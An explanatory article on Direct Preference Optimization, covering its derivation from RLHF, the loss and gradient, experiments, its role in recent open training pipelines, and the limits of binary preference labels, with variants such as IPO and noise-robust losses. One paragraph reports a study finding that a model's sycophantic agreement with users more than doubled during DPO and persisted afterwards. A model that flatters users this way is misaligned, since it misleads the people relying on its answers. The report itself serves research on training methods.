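# Direct Preference Optimization and its pairwise training signal: forming pairs, diversifying data and grading preferences

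## How Direct Preference Optimization learns from pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another language model has judged better. The better response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

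A pair records which response won, but not by how much or why, and it contains no information about responses that nobody sampled. The people who assemble the pairs therefore strongly influence how the trained model turns out. The extent of their influence depends on what information the loss uses from each pair, and the loss is easiest to understand as a rewriting of the older method.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

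A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and π(y | x) denotes the probability of response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over actions is called a *policy*, and the word now also refers to the language model being trained.

A model pretrained on a large body of text can continue a document in almost any manner, good or bad. Developers usually narrow its behavior first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Imitation has limits, which Rafailov and colleagues illustrate with a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it half the time. Developers can also train a model on comparisons between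 answers. These are often easier to collect than expert answers, since a person can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write a very good one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons to train the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces the standard pipeline through work on summarization in 2020 to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models of 2022. People preferred InstructGPT to much larger models without this training. After SFT, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and human raters compare them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), with higher scores for the responses raters preferred.

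Connecting scores to choices takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. On this model the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of several responses. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

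In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward higher scores. The objective, averaged over prompts, has a penalty attached:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to strange text that happens to score well,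 or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

This last stage also takes the most memory and computation. A response consists of discrete tokens, so the gradient cannot pass directly through the sampling step. Developers have therefore mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. PPO needs an additional network, a critic that estimates how much reward to expect, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this adds memory and computation. Training therefore involves four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic), and the policy has to generate text throughout.

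### From a reward to a log-ratio

DPO removes the reward model and the sampling loop. It does so by solving the RLHF objective on paper.

Fix a prompt and a reward function, and suppose for the moment that the policy could be any distribution over responses whatever. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns it into a minimization, over π, of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)$$

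The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which puts π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) in the denominator. These products do not sum to 1 across responses, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by their sum fixes that. Call the sum Z(x):

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and the normalized distribution, minus log Z(x). No choice of π changes log Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

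$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. A smaller β strengthens this reweighting. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one response's odds against another by about 2.7 when β = 0.1, but only by about 1.1 when β = 1.

This formula was known before DPO and did not help much, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around instead, solving for the reward:

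$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward function is thus a log-ratio between its own best policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another response to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both and vanishes:

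$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, likewise explains that DPO uses two answers to the same prompt because the normalizing term is intractable for a single answer.

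If the two responses answered different prompts, x₁ and x₂, the subtraction would leave the intractable term β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂). Adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that prompt nor the best policy. Comparisons within a prompt therefore can't determine the overall reward level, so DPO doesn't learn whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the pure log-ratio form of the reward loses no generality. Among all the reward functions that differ only by a prompt-specific amount, exactly one has this form, provided that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The proof assumes a policy that can take any shape, so it doesn't show how well a finite network will do with a finite set of pairs.

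The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the trainable policy π_θ and ask which parameters θ make the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

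The term β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the *implicit reward* of a response, and the difference inside the parentheses, chosen minus rejected, is the *margin*. The formula has the same form as the loss for a reward model, except that the scores come from the policy itself.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a single pair moves the model. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

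The bracket on the right sets the direction. A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how the policy currently orders the pair. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has much the higher implicit reward and close to 0 when the policy already separates the two correctly by a wide margin. The leading β scales the whole step. (An appendix to the 2023 paper has the chosen and rejected terms the wrong way round inside the weight; the formula in its main text is the correct one.)

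Training can fail without this weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones but doesn't weight the examples. On summarization prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

Take a pair partway through training, with β = 0.1. Suppose the log-ratio of the chosen response is +2, which means that the policy makes it about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does. Suppose the log-ratio of the rejected response is −3, so that its probability has dropped to about a twentieth. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, and the weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. A few neighbouring cases put these numbers in context:

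| β | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 0.1 | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | +2 | −3 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.076 |

Every pair starts at the values in the top row because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. In the third row, the pair is in the wrong order, so the weight rises. The bottom row uses the same log-ratios as the worked example, but a β five times as large has already brought the loss close to zero.

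β also multiplies the gradient, so a pair's effect on the policy depends on the product of β and the weight. At log-ratios of +2 and −3, this product is about 0.038 for both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, so the pair has about the same effect at either setting. If the gap between the log-ratios grows from 5 to 10, the product falls to 0.027 for β = 0.1 and 0.003 for β = 0.5. The larger β restrains the policy because the pair's effect fades sooner, while the policy is still close to the reference model.

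The loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, 0.474, as +2 and −3, even though −1 means the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training. DPO enforces an order between the two responses but does not determine where the freed probability goes.

### The basic procedure

The recipe in the 2023 paper is short:

1. For each prompt, sample two responses from the SFT model.
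2. Have people (or a judge) label which of the two is better.
3. Freeze a copy of the SFT model as the reference model.
4. Train the policy, which starts from the same SFT model, to lower the DPO loss on the labelled pairs.

Many users skip the first two steps and take a public preference dataset, whose responses may come from a model they do not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses alone and using the result as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data. Their default settings were β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Step 4 saves compute because it generates no text, but the pairs therefore stay fixed while the policy moves away from the model that generated them.

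Later recipes often change the loss slightly. A log-ratio can build up over the many tokens of a long response, so Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Earlier work found that this variant performs better and reduces the bias toward length. It also changes what a given β means, so values of β can only be compared between recipes that use the same loss. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated the DPO stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with β = 5, fifty times the 2023 default. Under the length-normalized loss, a β of 5 on 100-token responses acts like a β of 0.05 in the original formula.

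### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters, small even then.

The sentiment task was the most controlled of them. The model, GPT-2-large, received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six possible pairs per opening, and used the classifier to label them. They then trained 22 policies using several methods and settings, and measured reward and KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since the two methods share an objective, this suggests that DPO optimizes it better, though the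 labels in this experiment were perfectly consistent with a known reward.

The summarization experiment used Reddit posts, human preference labels from the 2020 work and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both with temperature (sampling randomness) set to zero. DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of a more computationally demanding baseline, which samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Fine-tuning only on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could drop to that of GPT-J before fine-tuning, while DPO's declined much less. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

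How far to trust a four-point lead depends on the judge, so the team also had people compare DPO and PPO summaries directly. The raters chose DPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate was 54% when the prompt included concision as a criterion and 47% under a plainer prompt, which would have made PPO the winner. The raters agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons, so their labels were noisy.

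The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, and GPT-4 judged the responses on helpfulness. No SFT model existed for this data, so the team trained a reference model on the chosen responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's own chosen responses, and it matched or exceeded a best-of-128 baseline. The paper plots these win rates but doesn't give exact figures. The comparison with PPO is weak because the one public PPO model the team tried did no better than the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO.

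The experiments gave good evidence that DPO could match RLHF with much less effort. They did not show whether this would hold for large models, and Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue training was a sign of over-optimization.

### DPO in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Since then, reinforcement learning has returned in another form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is now used alongside DPO. In mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right. RLVR trains on the result of that check, so it does not depend on a reward model that may be unreliable.

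Several open pipelines use DPO as the middle stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopted the sequence of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR from Tülu 3, an earlier open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept this order for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, both for the Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and for the Instruct models, which answer directly. It also extended the last stage to general chat, where a language-model judge scores the responses.

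Their report includes a direct test of whether the DPO stage is worth having. Starting from the 7B Think model after SFT, they ran each combination of the later stages, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning where it applied:

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
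| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Using both DPO and reinforcement learning gives the best average score. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the model without DPO never comes out ahead after reinforcement learning. This is slightly too strong, because that model leads by half a point on IFEval and by 0.2 on a set of logic puzzles. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps this small could be due to chance. The two-point average lead from including DPO is better evidence, though it still comes from one model.

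DPO can help a later reinforcement learning stage, even though that stage has its own, more reliable signal, by giving it more correct attempts to reinforce. Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to the practitioners' book *What Broke & Why* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues found that, with up to 32 attempts at a competition problem, a model was more likely to succeed at least once after DPO than after SFT alone.

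DPO also improved a development model using responses that were no longer useful for imitation. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on those same responses, each paired with one from a far weaker model, raised it to 72.9. Most earlier builders of reasoning models had left out preference tuning because they believed it did more for style and values than for ability.

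The 32B Instruct model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2025 rose throughout, from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning.

Other developers use DPO at different stages of training. The reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026) go through it last, after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation and instruction following. They use an online version, in which the model being trained writes the responses and a reward model scores them after the reasoning is removed. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary chat model whose training ends with DPO on Olmo 3's preference data. *Limite 1B* (2026) applies a single pass of length-normalized DPO after distillation from a teacher model and before alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

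Some pipelines skip DPO. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to RLVR because every training prompt had an answer that a program could check, and *What Broke & Why* describes skipping preference tuning as common for this kind of reasoning and agent work. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage for open-ended quality, where no such check exists and DPO would be the obvious candidate. It uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead, so that the training signal acts on what the policy currently writes rather than on a fixed set of pairs. Curci and colleagues defend DPO for its low cost, its usefulness where answers are hard to check, and the better starting point it gives RLVR. These examples come from openly documented models, many of them small, and don't show what the largest commercial laboratories do.

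Behavior that a model learns during DPO can persist through later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often the 7B Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users over the course of its training. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

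## What a better-or-worse label leaves out

Suppose a model writes three answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Answer A is clear and correct. Answer B makes the same points in slightly clumsier sentences. Answer C wrongly explains the color as a reflection of the sea. If their true rewards are 7.5, 7.4 and 0, then under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead of 0.1 over B means that raters prefer A in 52.5% of comparisons, and its lead of 7.5 over C means that they prefer A in 99.9%.

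If a rater compares A with B and with C and picks A both times, the dataset gains two pairs, A over B and A over C. Both pairs enter the DPO loss in the same form, so the first update pushes against B, a good answer, with the same weight as against C.

Besides the strength of a preference, the label leaves out ties and the rater's reasons. A rater who thinks two answers are equally good may have to pick one anyway, and the arbitrary pick looks like any other label. A rater who prefers A to C for its accuracy produces the same label as one who prefers it for its tone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, describe a binary label as a target that puts all the probability on the chosen response and none on the rejected one, and add that the loss ignores every other plausible response to the prompt.

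Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a reference model that gives three responses equal probability, and data that compare only two of them. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. If the right ratio is 2 to 1, a policy that writes the third response 10% of the time fits as well as one that writes it 91% of the time. They show this for their own loss, but the DPO loss also depends only on the ratio between the two compared responses, so the argument applies to DPO too.

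### Recovering strength from repeated labels

Many labels on the same pair would reveal how strong the preference is. Let p be the share of labels that favor A over B, and m the margin between them. Averaged over those labels, the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(m)\;-\;(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest where σ(m) = p, or m = log(p/(1 − p)). A 52.5% share gives a margin of 0.1, and an 80% share gives 1.4. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If one score per response can account for the preferences, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on unlimited data recovers the true preference probability for every pair compared in the data.

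Measuring the strength of a preference from real data can take many labels. With a lead of 0.1, A wins 52.5% of comparisons, and a project would need about 1,600 labels on that one pair to distinguish this rate from an even split by two standard errors. With A's lead of 7.5 over C, C would win about once in 1,800 comparisons, so even a hundred raters would probably all choose A. A single label gives almost no information about strength, because A is only 1.9 times as likely to win with the larger lead as with the smaller one.

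### Labels that never vary

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have only two responses and one label per prompt. In such data the preference probability p is 1 for every pair, and no finite margin minimizes the loss. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.693 at a margin of 0 to 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that reward models have the same problem, since a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward.

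Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model ineffective. The best policy depends on rewards divided by β, and dividing an infinite reward difference by β leaves it infinite, so the rejected response gets probability zero whether β is 0.01 or 100. This can happen even when the true preference isn't one-sided. If A really wins 80% of the time, three labels on the pair still all agree about half the time, and a single label always makes the preference look one-sided.

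RLHF is less prone to this, they argue, because developers regularize the reward model and in practice it underfits the labels. Its rewards stay finite, which keeps the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinite magnitude in practice, and that the resulting policies are often degenerate.

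In practice, though, training stops after a finite number of steps, and the shrinking weight slows it before then. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trained GPT-2-large on a film-review task like that of Rafailov and colleagues, using 10,000 pairs with error-free labels. The mean reward was 0.99 after 200 steps of 16 pairs each and the same after 1,000 steps, which is fewer than two passes through the data. Perfectly consistent labels therefore did no visible harm to the reward. But the theoretical argument is about how far the policy moves from the reference model, which the reward does not measure.

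### Identity Preference Optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize a response's average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win probability from 99% to 99.6% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. It too can train directly on pairs, with a squared loss:

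$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The IPO loss sets a finite target of 1/(2β) for the gap between the two log-ratios, which is 5 when β = 0.1. A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 is already at the target, so its IPO gradient is zero, while DPO still widens the gap with a weight of 0.378. If the gap grows past 5, IPO narrows it.

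If the reference model writes two responses equally often and one of them always wins, a model trained with DPO ends up writing the winner 100% of the time at any β. With IPO, it writes the winner 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, so β again controls the distance from the reference model. In the researchers' simulations with three possible responses, DPO also drove a response that never won to probability zero, whatever the β. Real data contain many such responses, since a rejected response that appears in only one pair has never won. None of their experiments used a language model.

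IPO gains this stability by losing some information about the strength of preferences. A over B, a near-tie, gets the same target of 5 as A over C, a clear win, so IPO limits the reward difference for both. Repeated labels restore part of the distinction. If a share p of labels favors A, the average target is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is 0.25 for A over B and almost 5 for A over C. Large differences are still compressed. A 90% win rate has a target of 4 and a 99.9% win rate a target of about 5, although the corresponding Bradley-Terry reward differences are 2.2 and 6.9.

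IPO also defines the reward differently. Hu and colleagues explain that a response's reward is its average win rate against responses from the reference model, so a mediocre answer can get a high reward if its competitors are bad. The derivation of IPO's squared loss assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is false when a developer deliberately pairs the best response with the worst.

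Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO or IPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was already optimal. Both losses apply the same restraint to every prompt. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) warns that both can also reduce performance on tasks from pretraining or SFT that have little to do with the preference data.

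### Wrong labels

Many labels are mistaken. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile raters among the causes. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, from both human and model annotators. It also cites one in which 10% more noise could cut DPO's win rate by 30%. These figures include ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. A rater who sincerely prefers B to A has made no mistake, even if most raters prefer A. If the probability of preferring A is 52.5%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will choose B 47.5% of the time, and that near-even split is evidence that the answers are close.

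A true error reverses the label the rater should have given. If this happens at random to a fraction ε of labels, the share favoring A changes from p to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.1, A's win rate over C drops from 99.9% to 90%, and the apparent difference in reward shrinks from 7.5 to 2.2. A's reward lead over B barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.08. Random errors therefore weaken the evidence for strong preferences the most.

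The usual remedy is label smoothing, which researchers also call conservative DPO. It treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Label smoothing uses the formula for repeated labels with p fixed at 1 − ε. Setting ε to 0.1 treats each pair as if nine out of ten raters had agreed with its label. The best margin is then finite, log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 in this case, so smoothing also keeps the margin from growing without limit, as it does when labels are unanimous. Like IPO, smoothing sets the same target for every pair.

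Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing does not undo the errors. It discounts evidence that the errors have already diluted. In the example, a true difference of 7.5 looks like 2.2 after the flips, and smoothing reduces it further, to 1.5. Their own loss corrects the bias by subtracting a share of the loss that the opposite label would have produced:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

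Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. It also adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair, so the push on a pair never fades. On a pair with a single label, the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. The correction works only if errors cancel across many pairs that share the same parameters. The losses compare as follows for a pair with one fixed label:

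| Loss | Best margin | Gap between log-ratios at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | no finite value | no finite value |
| IPO | 0.5 | 5 |
| DPO with label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, ε = 0.1 | no finite value | no finite value |

To test the losses, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in their film-review data. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for DPO with smoothing, 0.82 for IPO and 0.99 for the robust loss. Scores varied widely between reviews, so DPO's small lead over smoothing and IPO may mean little. At 400 steps, DPO was well behind both. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ε set to 0.1, the win rate improved over the SFT model by 46% with DPO, 39% with smoothing and 51% with the robust loss. Neither test shows that smoothing reliably improves on DPO.

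Conditions in the film-review test favored the robust loss, because the researchers flipped labels at random and knew how often. Real raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs. Correcting the bias also doesn't restore the lost information. The researchers estimate that with an error rate of ε, training needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same quality, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% errors and 25 times as many with 40%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds DPO vulnerable to flipped pairs, though less so to noise in the individual responses.

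### Disagreement and cycles

Raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the share of people who would prefer one response to the other. A 52.5% share could arise because everyone is nearly indifferent or because two groups of almost equal size strongly disagree. The best compromise may differ between these cases, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns both a reward difference of 0.1.

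Liu and colleagues point out that treating all raters alike also tilts the model toward the majority. They describe EM-DPO, which infers different types of preference from the data and learns a policy for each. An extension, MinMax-DPO, then compares policies by their worst result for any group and chooses the one where that result is best.

One person's criteria can conflict in the same way. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, has separate ratings of each response for criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, and Sun and colleagues note that these ratings often favor different responses. In general, no single reward can match the ranking under every criterion, and a binary label doesn't record the trade-off that decided the comparison.

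Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's ranking is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

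According to Pukdee and colleagues, a single reward exists exactly when each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds around a loop of three comparisons must then multiply to 1, but in this example they multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives the closest probabilities that a single reward can represent. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the responses get equal rewards, and the predicted probability for every pair is 50% instead of two-thirds.

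The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) stresses that IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. IPO can do without it because an average win rate exists even when preferences form a cycle. But IPO doesn't preserve the cycle either, since A, B and C have the same average win rate and it also treats them as equal.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO and DPO on four responses. Three form a cycle in which the first beats the second 99% of the time, and the fourth beats each of the other three 75% of the time. IPO favored the fourth response, while DPO favored the first, apparently because it beat the second so often. The DPO result is puzzling because, when every pair occurs equally often, the exact Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total win rate, and the fourth response has the highest. The difference may therefore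 come from how the simulation sampled or trained rather than from the loss itself.

Developers can rule out preference cycles by how they form pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if one generator writes all the chosen responses and another independently writes all the rejected ones, a single reward always fits the data. That reward measures how much more likely the first generator is to write a response than the second. Whether it also measures quality depends on how the generators differ.

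### The case for binary labels

A binary label is easy to collect, and people may give it more reliably than a score. Two raters who agree on which answer is better can still disagree about whether it deserves a 6 or an 8. Pukdee and colleagues assume that comparing answers is often far easier than assigning calibrated scores, but they don't test this on raters.

The stronger defense is that a model can learn how strong a preference is from many different pairs, even if each pair has only one label. If the answers in 10,000 pairs differ only in whether they include an example, and the answer with the example wins 5,250 times, a model with one parameter for this feature learns a reward difference of 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a version of this for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. With clean labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and data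 that cover the features well, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as many pairs halve it. Their guarantee for neural networks is weaker and includes an error that more data does not remove. A large network can also memorize individual pairs, in which case the problem of unanimous labels returns.

Experiments partly support the defense. In the 2023 sentiment experiment, DPO was trained on labels that contained no information about the strength of preferences, yet it reached the best trade-off between reward and divergence. But when Sun and colleagues compared DPO with a listwise loss that uses several responses and several criteria per prompt, the listwise loss averaged 1 to 5 points higher on six benchmarks across four models. They changed the number of responses and the criteria together, so the gain can't be credited to either one alone.

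The most direct evidence comes from training a policy to match the rewards of a separate reward model, which indicate both which response is better and by how much. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on reward model distillation, reports that this method performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased.

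## Choosing prompts and generators for diverse data

A judge can rank only the responses it is given. If every sampled answer to "Why is the sky blue?" leaves out the scattering of light, no label can directly favor an answer that explains it. The choice of prompts and of the models that answer them therefore limits what a model can learn from even perfectly accurate labels.

### Four kinds of diversity

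"Diverse" preference data can mean varied prompts, varied responses to each prompt, varied generators (the models that write the responses) or varied labellers. A dataset can have plenty of one kind of diversity and little of another.

Varied prompts give the model practice on the range of tasks that users will bring. Sorting prompts into task categories is one way to measure this variety. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to assign the prompts of five open preference datasets to 12 categories. In the four datasets that aren't limited to code, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up 2% to 6% each. Such categories are easy to read but coarse, since a thousand copies of one algebra exercise count the same as a thousand different problems. A finer method converts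 each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and groups nearby vectors into clusters. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided the prompts of Anthropic's dialogue dataset into 125 clusters this way.

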